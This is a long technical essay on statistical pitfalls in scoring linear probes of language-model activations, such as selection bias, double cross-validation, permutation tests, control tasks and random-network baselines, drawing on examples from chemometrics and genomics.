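Any ranking also needs a cut-off. Uninformative variable elimination (UVE), which Centner, Massart and colleagues developed for PLS, uses artificial noise to set one. The chemist adds as many columns of random numbers as there are real variables, scaled down to around 10⁻¹⁰ so that they hardly affect the model. The chemist then refits the model with each sample left out in turn, and divides each coefficient's mean by its standard deviation across the refits. This ratio measures the coefficient's stability and doesn't depend on the variable's scale, so real and artificial columns can be compared. UVE drops every real variable whose absolute ratio is below the largest absolute ratio among the artificial ones. A more lenient version replaces that maximum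 with a high percentile.

If a layer's 4,096 activations were independent noise, UVE would keep about one of them, because each would have a 1 in 4,097 chance of beating all 4,096 artificial columns. A rule that keeps the ten best neurons would still return ten. UVE is less reliable on collinear data, where an uninformative activation that varies together with informative ones can have a stable coefficient and be kept. It also uses every sample's label, so a score computed on the same samples still has selection bias.

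### Ten neurons out of pure noise

The potential size of the bias is easiest to see in data with no signal. Suppose the 4,096 activations at one layer are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, unrelated to the labels. For each neuron, the researcher computes the difference between its mean activations over the 50 true and the 50 false statements. The researcher keeps the ten neurons with the largest absolute differences and only then runs five-fold cross-validation on them.

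Each difference in class means has a standard deviation of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The ten selected neurons are 0.24% of 4,096. The most extreme 0.24% of a normal distribution lies more than 3.03 standard deviations from the mean, and 3.3 on average, so the class means of a selected neuron differ by about 3.3 × 0.2 = 0.66. If the probe adds up the ten activations, after reversing the sign of those that are higher for false statements, true statements score 10 × 0.66 = 6.6 higher on average than false ones. Scores within each class have a standard deviation of about √10 = 3.16. A threshold halfway between the class averages is 3.3 from each, or 3.3/3.16 = 1.04 standard deviations, which corresponds to an accuracy of 85%. A probe that re-estimates its weights in every fold would score about one percentage point lower.

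On new statements the accuracy would be 50%. Cross-validation misses the problem because the researcher used all 100 statements to choose the neurons. Each neuron was chosen partly for its values on the 20 statements in each test fold, so the gap of 0.66 is present in the test folds too. If the researcher chose ten neurons separately for each fold, using only the 80 training statements, the cross-validated accuracy would also be about 50%.

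The same steps give a general approximation. If the researcher keeps k neurons on the basis of n statements, and their differences average z standard deviations, the apparent accuracy is

Φ(z√(k/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The true accuracy is 50% in every row of this table:

| Noise activations to choose from | Neurons kept | Statements | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
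| 4,096 (one layer) | 1 | 100 | 65% |
| 4,096 | 10 | 100 | 85% |
| 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 99% |
| 131,072 (all 32 layers) | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 4,096 | 10 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 4,096 | 10 | 10,000 | 54% |

Searching 32 times as many neurons inflates the score by only six more points. Keeping more of them inflates it much more, because many small chance differences add up. The bias shrinks quickly as the number of statements grows.

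### Selection bias in gene and metabolite data

Ambroise and McLachlan obtained a similar result with real measurements. They used data on the activity of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue. They shuffled the labels 20 times, and each time selected genes by repeatedly training a linear support vector machine and dropping the genes with the smallest weights. When they cross-validated only the final set of genes, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and around 10% with eight. When they repeated the selection within every fold, the error was between 40% and 45%. This is about right, since guessing each class as often as it occurs would be wrong 46% of the time, and it shows that the errors from cross-validating only the final set were far too low. For eight genes out of 2,000, the approximation above gives an error of about 12%, close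 to the measured 10%, although real genes are correlated and the selection method was not a filter.

With the correct labels, the bias was smaller but still large enough to mislead. Ambroise and McLachlan added genes one at a time to another linear classifier, Fisher's discriminant. When they selected genes before cross-validation, the error on the colon data was 6.5% with three genes. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the error was about 15% with more than seven genes. On 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes each, the corresponding errors were zero and roughly 5%. The two types of leukaemia are easier to tell apart, which leaves less room for inflation. For the same reason, selection can add little to the measured accuracy of a truth probe whose real accuracy is 98%, but a great deal to that of a probe close to chance.

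Splitting the data after the selection doesn't help, even if the split is repeated many times. Ambroise and McLachlan discuss how Xiong and colleagues chose three genes using all the tissue samples, then averaged the error over 200 random divisions into training and test sets. The estimated error on the leukaemia data was still zero, because the samples in every test set had already been used to choose the genes.

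In chemometrics, Kuligowski, Pérez Guaita and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in PLS-DA models of metabolites, the small molecules in blood or tissue. They report that cross-validated results are too optimistic if variables were selected using the entire data set, and that the risk of chance correlations depends on the ratio of variables to samples. Suppose an analyst measures 60 samples, 30 from each of two classes, and keeps the ten variables that differ most between the classes. If every variable is noise, the approximation above gives an apparent accuracy of about 84% when there are 250 variables to choose from and 90% when there are 2,000. Kuligowski and colleagues recommend a permutation test that repeats the variable selection each time the labels are shuffled, and they tried it with two selection methods on experimental and simulated data. This test can show that a score is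 better than chance, but it doesn't correct the inflated score.

### Double cross-validation

Westad and Marini warn that ordinary cross-validation cannot show which of many models is best when variable selection is involved. They suggest cross model validation, another name for double cross-validation, and cite work including a 2006 paper by Anderssen, Dyrstad, Westad and Martens on over-optimism in variable selection. The principle is to redo every label-dependent choice from scratch, without using the statements that will test it.

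Suppose the researcher wants to choose among 32 layers, three token positions and five penalties, which makes 480 combinations. With 100 statements on ten topics, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside the 20 statements on two of the topics as the outer test fold.
2. Divide the other 80 statements into four inner folds of two topics each.
3. For each of the 480 combinations, train a probe on three inner folds and score it on the fourth, until each inner fold has served as the test fold once. If the procedure includes a selection of neurons, use only the three training folds for it.
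4. Take the combination with the best average score, and repeat the selection and training with it on all 80 statements.
5. Use the resulting probe once, to predict the 20 statements from step 1.
6. Repeat all of this for the other four pairs of topics, and compute the accuracy over the 100 outer predictions.

The researcher builds the probe for later use by applying steps 2 to 4 to all 100 statements. The outer accuracy estimates how well a probe built this way will predict.

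The procedure requires 480 × 4 × 5 = 9,600 fits for the inner loops and five more for step 4, compared with 2,400 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation of the same combinations. This is practical for probes because the researcher can run the network once on each statement and store the activations. The smaller training sets are a more noticeable drawback. The inner probes train on only 60 statements, which makes the choice among the combinations noisier. The outer probes train on 80, so the outer score tends to slightly underestimate how well a final probe trained on all 100 would perform.

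Both loops of double cross-validation need whole topics as folds. In the oat-flour experiment, choosing the number of PLS components with random folds gave two too many, even though the test harvest was entirely separate. Double cross-validation cannot show that a probe relies on a property that happens to accompany truth in all ten topics, because such a probe will do well in the outer folds too.

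The outer score evaluates the whole selection procedure, not any one layer. If the five rounds choose layers 13, 15, 15, 18 and 21, an outer accuracy of 86% is evidence that truth can be decoded from this network, but not that it is located at layer 15. Ambroise and McLachlan note that generally at most a few of the genes chosen within a fold are also chosen on the full data. This instability is worth reporting. *A retrospective look at cross model validation and its applicability* (2021) counts how often each wavelength is significant across the rounds and keeps those that often are. For infrared spectra of marzipan and near-infrared spectra of diesel fuel, the resulting bands closely matched the chemical interpretation in the literature. A prober could likewise count how often each layer or neuron is chosen.

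Selection bias returns if a researcher runs double cross-validation for several kinds of probe and reports only the best result, because the outer folds were then used to choose the probe. The safest protection is a final test set that stays untouched until every decision is made. Westad and Marini mention a three-way split of this kind, in which a last "verification set" plays no part in selecting variables. Chemists with 60 samples can rarely spare such a set, but it is usually feasible for probe researchers with thousands of statements on hundreds of topics, and simpler for them than double cross-validation.

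### When selection improves a model

None of this is a reason to avoid selection altogether. Westad and Marini predict the extract (dissolved solids) of beer from spectra with 926 wavelengths. The detector was saturated at around 400 of them, and the readings there were mostly noise. They built models on 40 beers and tested them on 20 others, first with all the wavelengths and then with only those whose coefficients differed significantly from zero.

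They estimated the uncertainty of the coefficients with the jack-knife and the bootstrap. The jack-knife refits the model while leaving out one group of beers at a time and measures how far each coefficient moves from its value in the full model. The bootstrap refits the model on 1,000 random resamples of the 40 beers.

| Wavelengths in the model | Error on the 40 beers it was fitted to | RMSEP on the 20 test beers |
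|---|---|---|
| All | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Chosen by jack-knife | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Chosen by bootstrap | 0.05 | 0.39 |

The tutorial's text gives 0.22 instead of 0.20 for the jack-knife, but the error fell by more than two thirds with either figure. The bootstrap produced smaller estimates of uncertainty, so many noisy wavelengths passed the significance test. Using 100,000 repetitions instead of 1,000 did not help. The noisy wavelengths also explain the low error of 0.05 on the beers used to fit the model, since a model can use them to fit its own samples more closely.

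The test beers were not used in the selection, so the improvement is real, although 20 beers give only a rough estimate of its size. Much of it probably came from discarding variables that the saturated detector had made useless, which were over 40% of the total. Activations have no comparable block of useless variables, so Ambroise and McLachlan's gene data may be a better guide. There, selection brought essentially no improvement. The error of the support vector machine stayed nearly constant until about 64 genes were left and then rose sharply. Selecting neurons is therefore more likely to simplify a probe than to improve it.

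### Layers, positions and penalties in practice

Choosing among even five penalties can inflate the score, though the risk is less obvious than when choosing among thousands of neurons. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show that one can overfit the criterion used to choose a model, just as one can overfit the training data. They argue that low variance in this criterion matters at least as much as a lack of bias. With 80 validation statements and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3.4 points, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one combination of layer, position and penalty is better than another. Averaging each layer's score with those of its neighbours before choosing would reduce the noise. Fixing the layer in advance, for instance by using the one that worked best on a different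 data set, causes no selection bias.

Results from a study of medical questions can show directly how choosing the layer affects the score of a probe that has learned nothing. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four language models to judge whether a proposed exam answer is correct. The training data were 400 textbook-style questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The main test used 100 other questions in four styles (textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial). For each model and style, they evaluated a probe at every second layer on the test data and reported the best layer.

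They also trained probes on shuffled labels. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, slightly below the chance level of 0.5. At the best layer, however, it averaged 0.557 over the 16 combinations of model and style, with a maximum of 0.622 for Gemma-3-4B on patient-style questions. A fair test therefore compares a real probe at its best layer with a shuffled-label probe at its own best layer. In textbook style, the real probes averaged 0.775, well above the 0.539 for shuffled labels. A single chance-level AUROC on 200 test items has a standard error of 0.041, so the best of about 15 independent layers would average 0.57. The observed 0.539 is lower, which fits the expectation that correlated layers inflate the score less, but it is an average over only four models.

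The margin is less reassuring for clinical notes. The best shuffled layers averaged 0.578 and the best real ones 0.631 on held-out questions. An earlier version of the evaluation, which included rewritten training questions, gave the real probes 0.704. It is unclear which real score should be compared with the shuffled one, because Mishra and colleagues quote the shuffled scores beside a range of real scores, 0.71 to 0.77, that fits the earlier version better.

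The choice of layer also affected how robust the probes appeared. Moving from textbook style to the other styles reduced AUROC by an average of 0.095 when each style had its own best layer, and by 0.160 when Mishra and colleagues chose one layer per model from the textbook results alone. Some of this difference may be genuine, since certain layers may suit clinical notes better than others. But a user with unlabelled notes cannot identify those layers, so 0.160 is the more realistic figure. Using it also changes a central comparison in the study. AUROC fell by 0.21 when the probes moved to a different exam collection, MedMCQA, at layers chosen on textbook questions. Mishra and colleagues describe this as roughly twice the loss from a change of style, but it is only about a third larger when the layer is chosen the same way for both.

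### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse probing applies variable selection to individual neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained probes limited to k neurons in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They varied k to see how many neurons a property requires. With k = 1, the probe is a single neuron with a threshold, and a high score suggests that the neuron specialises in the property.

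How seriously to take such a result depends on the size of the data set. On 100 statements, the best of 4,096 noise neurons would appear to classify 65% correctly, as in the table above. With 10,000 independent labelled tokens, the figure drops below 52%. But tokens from the same text are related, so the effective sample size may be much smaller.

The score of a sparse probe also depends on both how well the ranking puts useful neurons at the top and how well the classifier uses the neurons it is given. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2022) points this out and criticises evaluating a ranking with the same probe that produced it. Suppose method A ranks neurons by the difference of class means, trains a logistic probe on the top ten and scores 85%. Method B ranks them by the weights of an L1-penalised probe and scores 80% with a simpler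 classifier. A's ranking may be better, or its classifier may be making up for a worse ranking. To find out, the researcher can train both classifiers on both sets of neurons and compare the four scores on test data that neither method has used.

Comparing the ten selected neurons with random sets of ten is also useful, because activations are collinear and a random set may contain much of the same information. If random sets reach 80% accuracy on average, 85% for the selected ten is poor evidence that the property is located in those neurons.

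Sparse autoencoders offer even more candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express an activation vector as a combination of features. It has many more features than the vector has dimensions, but only a few are active for any given input. Training the autoencoder causes no selection bias because it does not use the labels, but searching the features for one that tracks truth does cause selection bias.

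Here the normal approximation no longer applies, because most features are zero for most statements. Suppose that 1,000 features unrelated to truth are each active on exactly three of the 100 statements. The probability that all three are true is (50 × 49 × 48)/(100 × 99 × 98), or about 12%. About 120 of these features would be active only on true statements and another 120 only on false ones, so they would all appear to respond to truth or falsehood without exception. To filter them out, the researcher can choose features on some topics and check them on others, where a feature unrelated to truth will be active on false statements about as often as on true ones. This check needs a large second set, because a feature active on only 3% of statements would be active on only about three of another 100.

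## Testing a probe's score against chance

Suppose the researcher leaves every choice to the inner loop of double cross-validation, and the resulting probe classifies 62 of the 100 statements correctly. This score has no selection bias, but it could still be luck. If each prediction were an independent coin toss, 62 or more would be right about 1% of the time. But cross-validated predictions are not independent, because the five probes share most of their training data and tend to get related statements right or wrong together. The chance level can also differ from 50%. In leave-one-out cross-validation on 50 true and 50 false statements, a useless probe that always predicts the more common training label gets every statement wrong, because leaving out a true statement makes "false" the more common label, and vice versa. A permutation test doesn't require a theory of these effects, because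 it measures how well the same procedure scores on labels that are unrelated to the activations.

### The permutation test in steps

1. Run the procedure on the real labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the 100 statements and leave the activations as they are.
3. Rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled labels, including every choice of layer, neurons and penalty, and record the score.
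4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled runs, and count the number b that score at least as high as the real one.
5. Compute p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

The p-value estimates how likely a score this high would be if labels and activations were unrelated. If four of 199 shuffled runs reach 62%, then p = 5/200 = 0.025.

The added 1 stands for the real run. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is one more random labelling, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With B = 199, the real score has a 1 in 200 chance of ranking first, and the formula gives p = 1/200 when it does. The simpler ratio b/B would give p = 0 in that case, which overstates the evidence.

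### Why selection belongs inside the shuffle

Skipping part of step 3 can make pure noise look significant. In the previous section, ten neurons picked from noise had an apparent accuracy of about 85%. If the researcher keeps those ten neurons and shuffles only the labels for the final probe, the shuffled runs score around 50%, give or take 5 points. None of them comes near 85%, so p is 0.005, the lowest value possible with 199 shuffles, even though the data contain no signal. If the researcher instead picks ten new neurons on every shuffle, the shuffled runs also reach about 85%, and the real score is no longer unusual.

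Full reruns take a lot of computation but are usually feasible. The double cross-validation described earlier takes 9,605 fits, so the real run and 199 shuffled runs need about 1.9 million fits. If each fit takes a hundredth of a second, the whole test takes a little over five hours on one processor core.

Researchers who model drug activity call this test y-randomisation. They predict a compound's biological effect from descriptors, numbers that describe its structure, and they usually select a few descriptors from a large pool. Choosing up to four of 53 descriptors gives 317,682 possible equations, and with few compounds the best of them may fit well whatever the measured effects are. *y-Randomization and Its Variants in QSPR/QSAR* (Rücker, Rücker and Meringer, 2007) compares the original model's r² (the share of variation it accounts for) with that of models built on shuffled effects.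 After each shuffle, the researcher must select descriptors again from the full original pool, using the original model-building procedure.

Readers often cannot run this test on a published equation because the descriptor values for the whole pool are unpublished. For such cases, Rücker and colleagues propose replacing the descriptors with random numbers and searching those in the same way. They tested several recently published equations, and some failed. In chemometrics, Kuligowski and colleagues' permutation test for PLS-DA also repeats the selection on each shuffle.

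For probes, y-randomisation has to compare scores on held-out data. The r² in question measures how well an equation fits the data used to build it, which is informative when the final equation has only four descriptors. But an unpenalised probe with 4,096 weights can fit any labelling of 100 statements, so every shuffled run would tie with the real one, and p would be 1 however much information the activations contained.

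### Thirty-two layers

With 199 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 1/200, or 0.005. That is enough for a layer fixed in advance, or for the double cross-validation above, which chooses the layer as part of the procedure. A researcher who tests all 32 layers separately needs a stricter threshold, because 32 independent tests at the 0.05 level would give at least one false positive 81% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and 0.05/32 is about 0.0016. Reaching that threshold takes at least 639 shuffles, which make the lowest possible p 1/640, and even then a layer passes only if its score beats every shuffled score.

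Taking the best layer's score in each shuffle gives the shuffled runs the same advantage as the real one. For each shuffle, the researcher uses the same shuffled labels for all 32 layers and keeps only the highest of the 32 scores. The researcher then compares the highest score from the real labels with the 199 highest scores from the shuffles. Because this is a single test, 199 shuffles are enough.

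This method is also more sensitive than Bonferroni when the layers' scores are correlated. Under the same normal approximation, with a standard deviation of 5 points per layer, a layer fixed in advance must score about 58% to be significant at the 0.05 level, and Bonferroni over 32 layers raises this to 65%. But if the scores of every pair of layers have a correlation of 0.9, the best shuffled layer exceeds 61% only one time in 20, so 61% is the right threshold. The researcher need not know the correlation, because shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, so the shuffled runs have the same correlation as the real one. Any layer above 61% counts as significant, even if it is not the best.

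Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, took most of these precautions with a probe that had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. Given 100 slightly awkward requests, Llama-3.3-70B asked for clarification or otherwise didn't answer in 42 cases. The probe used the activations just before each response to predict whether the model would answer. Jalal-Kamali used five-fold cross-validation, chose the penalty in an inner loop, and reran the entire procedure on 200 shuffles per layer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.63 at layer 0 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards. From layer 16 onwards, the real probe beat all 200 shuffled runs, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

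The study covers 20 layers, every fourth one from 0 to 76, and describes no correction across them, although it corrects its 330 comparisons of the models' behaviour. A Bonferroni correction over 20 layers would require a p-value of at most 0.0025, which no layer can reach with 200 shuffles. This hardly matters for the main result, a balanced accuracy of 0.87. If the predictions were coin tosses, balanced accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so 0.87 is about seven standard deviations above chance. A correction could matter for layers 4, 8 and 12, which the study counts as better than chance but does not list among those that beat every shuffle.

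### A formula for chance scores

Shuffling takes time, so a formula for the spread of chance scores is tempting. For the AUROC on a single held-out set with n₊ positive and n₋ negative cases, the standard deviation under chance is

σ₀ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12 n₊n₋)]

With 50 cases of each kind, the standard error of the AUROC under chance is 0.058, so an AUROC above about 0.595 (0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058) would be significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test.

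In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured how far cross-validated scores depart from this formula. Their probes detect demographic information in activations, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. To calibrate the test, they ran the same procedure on random numbers, with five grouped folds and five random splits, repeating it 1,000 times in most settings. The average AUROC was close to 0.5, but its standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀ because the probes for different folds share training labels. A test at the 5% level therefore gave false positives 6.7% to 11% of the time. Treating the five splits as independent results raised the false positive rate to between 22% and 32%, since splitting the same sentences again adds no new data.

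Hai and Li instead assume a standard deviation of 1.4σ₀, which lowered the rate to between 1.7% and 4.1%. In the example with 50 cases of each kind, the threshold rises from 0.595 to 0.634. The stricter test removed 14 of the 176 detections in one of their main experiments, and all 14 were in settings where few sentences contained demographic information. They also simulated families of 24 tests on noise. Without the wider standard deviation or a correction for multiple tests, 83% to 95% of the families contained at least one false positive. With both, at most 3% did in the settings with 1,000 runs.

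The factor of 1.4 suits Hai and Li's procedure and may be too small for others. At the same sample size, the spread was somewhat larger with 768 features than with 64, and a typical probe has several thousand. When they drew more sentences than their pool contained, so some were repeated, the standard deviation was 1.92 times σ₀ and even the stricter test gave 12% false positives. A permutation test that reruns the cross-validation needs no correction factor, because its shuffled runs have the same dependence between folds.

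### Shuffling within topics

An ordinary shuffle can destroy the link between truth and topic as well as the link between truth and activations. Suppose that eight of the ten statements were true on each of five topics, and only two of ten on each of the other five. If every topic appears in both the training and test data, a probe that only recognises topics will be right on 80% of the statements. The shuffled runs will score around 50%, because shuffling evens out the proportion of true statements across topics. The 80% therefore looks highly significant, and in a sense it is, because topic does predict truth in these data.

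To test whether the probe can separate true from false statements on the same topic, the researcher shuffles labels only among the ten statements of each topic. Each topic keeps its number of true statements, so probes trained on the shuffled labels can use topic to predict them as well as the real probe can. The real probe must now score above about 80%. If the statements come in matched pairs, one true and one false, the researcher instead tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its labels.

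When related rows always share a label, the opposite adjustment is necessary, and the researcher should shuffle labels among groups of rows. If each of the 100 statements came in ten paraphrases, for example, all ten should get the same new label. Shuffling the 1,000 rows individually would give different labels to paraphrases of one statement, which never happens in the real data. It would also treat the rows as independent, so chance accuracies would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. But a probe that treats all paraphrases of a statement alike effectively makes only 100 predictions, and its chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points. An accuracy of 55%, which is one standard deviation above chance for this probe, would then appear to be more than three above.

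### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined another way a good score can mislead. A powerful probe with plenty of data may learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the word. To measure this ability, they invented control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags, weighted by tag frequency, and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

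Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input:

| Probe and activations | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
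| Linear probe, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear probe, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the neural network probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it can memorise nearly all the arbitrary tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of limiting such probes at the time, did not reliably help.

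Selectivity measures a probe's capacity to memorise and has no direct bearing on statistical significance. The neural network probe's 97.3% accuracy would be overwhelmingly significant in a permutation test, despite its selectivity of 4.5. If the researcher shuffled the tags token by token, hardly anything learnt in training would apply to the test text, and no probe could do much better than always predicting the most common tag. Probes reach 71% or 93% on control labels because a word has the same label in the training and test sets. High selectivity can also arise by chance. On 20 test statements, scores of 12 and 9 correct give a selectivity of 15 points, which is well within random variation.

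The invented example has no obvious control task. Each statement occurs only once, so if the researcher labelled the statements at random, no probe could learn anything from the training set that would help it predict the held-out labels, and any probe would score about 50%. Giving each topic a random label would produce the same result, because whole topics are held out. Control tasks are useful when the same word, name or template occurs in both the training and test data.

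Control accuracy also depends on the activations, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) queries the network with trained prompts instead of a separate classifier. Its probe scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, but other results in the paper contradicted that ranking. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, with no help from the network. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this criticism, since the control accuracy of the same linear probe ranges from 65.2% to 75.7% depending on which activations it receives.

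Hewitt and Liang use this dependence to compare layers. A probe on layer 1 of ELMo predicts the real tags slightly better than a probe on layer 2, but it also memorises words more easily. Its higher score may therefore come from word identity, which helps with tagging, rather than from a better representation of grammar. The results fit this explanation but do not prove that the layer 1 probe relies more on word identity when it predicts real tags.

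Later work often doesn't distinguish control tasks from shuffled labels. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as assigning random labels to the inputs, but omit the rule that a repeated word keeps its label. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes for geographical knowledge, shuffles the target values ten times, calls this a control task and uses the average score as its baseline. A permutation test also starts by shuffling the targets, but with only ten shuffles p cannot be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09, and the average alone does not show how much chance scores vary.

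### Controls for token position

Control tasks can be built around any feature a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas built theirs around token position. They had two models write out their reasoning, saved the activations at each token, and inserted them one at a time into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled an activation vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. They used linear probes to predict this label from the vector, keeping all vectors from one question in the same fold. Vectors from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by inferring position alone.

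Their "origin" control gives all vectors at the same position one random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for all occurrences of a word. Their "within-position" control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, separately in each fold, so that every position keeps its success rate. The AUROC averaged over 25 tasks was as follows:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
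|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes can thus partly infer position, but the success rates of the positions account for little of the real score. The averages do not show that one probe, for Qwen on questions about causal judgement, clearly failed. Its real AUROC was 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 between folds, and its selectivity was −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position control. The second selectivity figure is positive, as it is for all 50 probes, but alone it is not evidence that this probe works. Repeating the within-position shuffle many times would give each probe a p-value, provided the shuffles also preserved any tendency of vectors from the same question to share a label.

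Mehrafarin and Konstas use a permutation test to compare tasks. For Llama, a probe trained on one task and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.71 if both tasks involved the same type of reasoning and 0.65 otherwise. The 600 pairs of tasks are far from independent because they involve only 25 tasks, so they shuffled the reasoning types among the tasks rather than the pairs and recomputed the difference each time. None of 100,000 shuffles matched the real difference, which gives p = 1/100,001.

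### Random networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues look for similar artefacts in studies of neural networks. In their simplest demonstration, they replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random ones. A probe on the randomised model still predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with better than chance accuracy.

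A permutation test might not expose this as an error, because sentiment can be decoded from a random network. Random layers scramble the information about which words a sentence contains without erasing it, and words such as "awful" and "superb" are good clues to sentiment. The random network is a baseline for the stronger claim that training has made the property easier to decode. Chemometrics has no equivalent baseline, because physical samples such as flour have no untrained version.

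Méloux and colleagues turned the comparison into a test by using random networks in place of shuffles. They trained probes on each layer of the real BERT and of 20 randomly re-initialised copies, then computed p with the same formula, where b is the number of copies whose probes do at least as well as the real network's. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences and ten-fold cross-validation, probes on every layer of the real BERT did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable.

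With only 20 random copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 0.05 level only if it beats all of them. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 copies. Another way to correct for testing 12 layers is to compare the real network's best layer with the best layer of each random copy. Without a correction, the part-of-speech result has the same weakness as the salmon study, though on a much smaller scale. The sentiment result is not good evidence that training made no difference, because the real network's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

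A probe can also score similarly on layers with different activations. In Hewitt and Liang's table, the linear probe scored 96.6% on the second layer of ELMo and 96.3% on the untrained network, but its control accuracy was 10.5 points lower on ELMo. A probe on the untrained network can rely more on word identity, while the trained layer supports similar accuracy with less reliance on it. From the accuracies alone, training would seem to have contributed almost nothing.

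In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small language model. For the baseline, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, so the baseline included any geographic information in the embeddings. The paper gives an R² of about 0.12 for the embeddings and then states that random layers decrease it to about 0.38, so either the verb or one of the figures must be wrong. This leaves it unclear whether random layers make the coordinates easier or harder to decode. The final layers of the trained network did about 25 standard deviations better than the random baseline. That is a large difference, but getting a p-value much below 0.048 would require assuming a shape for the baseline distribution, and 20 networks are too few to confirm one.

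A trained network can also serve as a baseline. Jalal-Kamali repeated the analysis of Llama-3.3-70B with activations from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which had read the same requests but had not written the responses. The probe on the smaller model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, presumably because some requests are plainly more ambiguous than others. The probe on the 70B model scored 14 points higher. The permutation test for the 70B model had compared 0.87 with a chance level of 0.5, but the smaller model's result shows that much of that gap need not reflect anything specific to the model that wrote the responses.

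Each baseline removes something different, as the table below shows. A probe trained on labels for some property other than truth can still beat all of them if the trained network represents that property.

| Baseline | What it destroys | What it leaves intact | What a clearly better real score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Every link between labels and activations | The activations, the number of labels in each class and the full selection procedure | The activations contain information about the labels |
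| Labels shuffled within topics | The link between labels and activations inside each topic | Each topic's share of true statements | The information goes beyond the topic |
| Control task | The link between labels and the real property | The activations, and one consistent label per word | Memorising words is not enough to explain the score |
| Random network | What the network learnt in the re-initialised weights | The inputs, their labels, the architecture and any weights the researcher kept | Training made the property easier to decode |

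## Checking whether the probe reads the property or a correlate of it

A probe can beat all of these baselines without reading truth. If the true statements in a data set tend to be longer than the false ones, a probe that reads only length will do better than probes trained on shuffled labels. It will also beat probes on random networks if training the network has made length easier to decode. Chemists ran into the same problem in the 1990s, after several papers reported measuring blood glucose by shining near-infrared light into the body.

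### Glucose models fitted to samples without glucose

Arnold, Burmeister and Small (1998), in *Phantom Glucose Calibration Models from Simulated Noninvasive Human Near-Infrared Spectra*, tested whether a calibration model could appear to predict glucose when the samples contained none. They made glucose-free laboratory samples whose spectra imitated those of human tissue, assigned a glucose value to each successive spectrum, and fitted PLS models to these values. The models could not predict values assigned at random, but they appeared to work when the values followed a pattern in time, with errors essentially identical to those in published reports of noninvasive glucose measurement. They attribute this to chance correlations in time between the assigned values and some uncontrolled experimental condition.

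Simple drifts can produce such a correlation. Suppose one disturbance grows in proportion to elapsed time t and another in proportion to t², with t running from 0 to 1 over the session. The weighted sum 4t − 4t² starts at 0, reaches 1 halfway through and returns to 0, which is roughly how blood glucose behaves after a meal. A PLS model with two components can find this combination.

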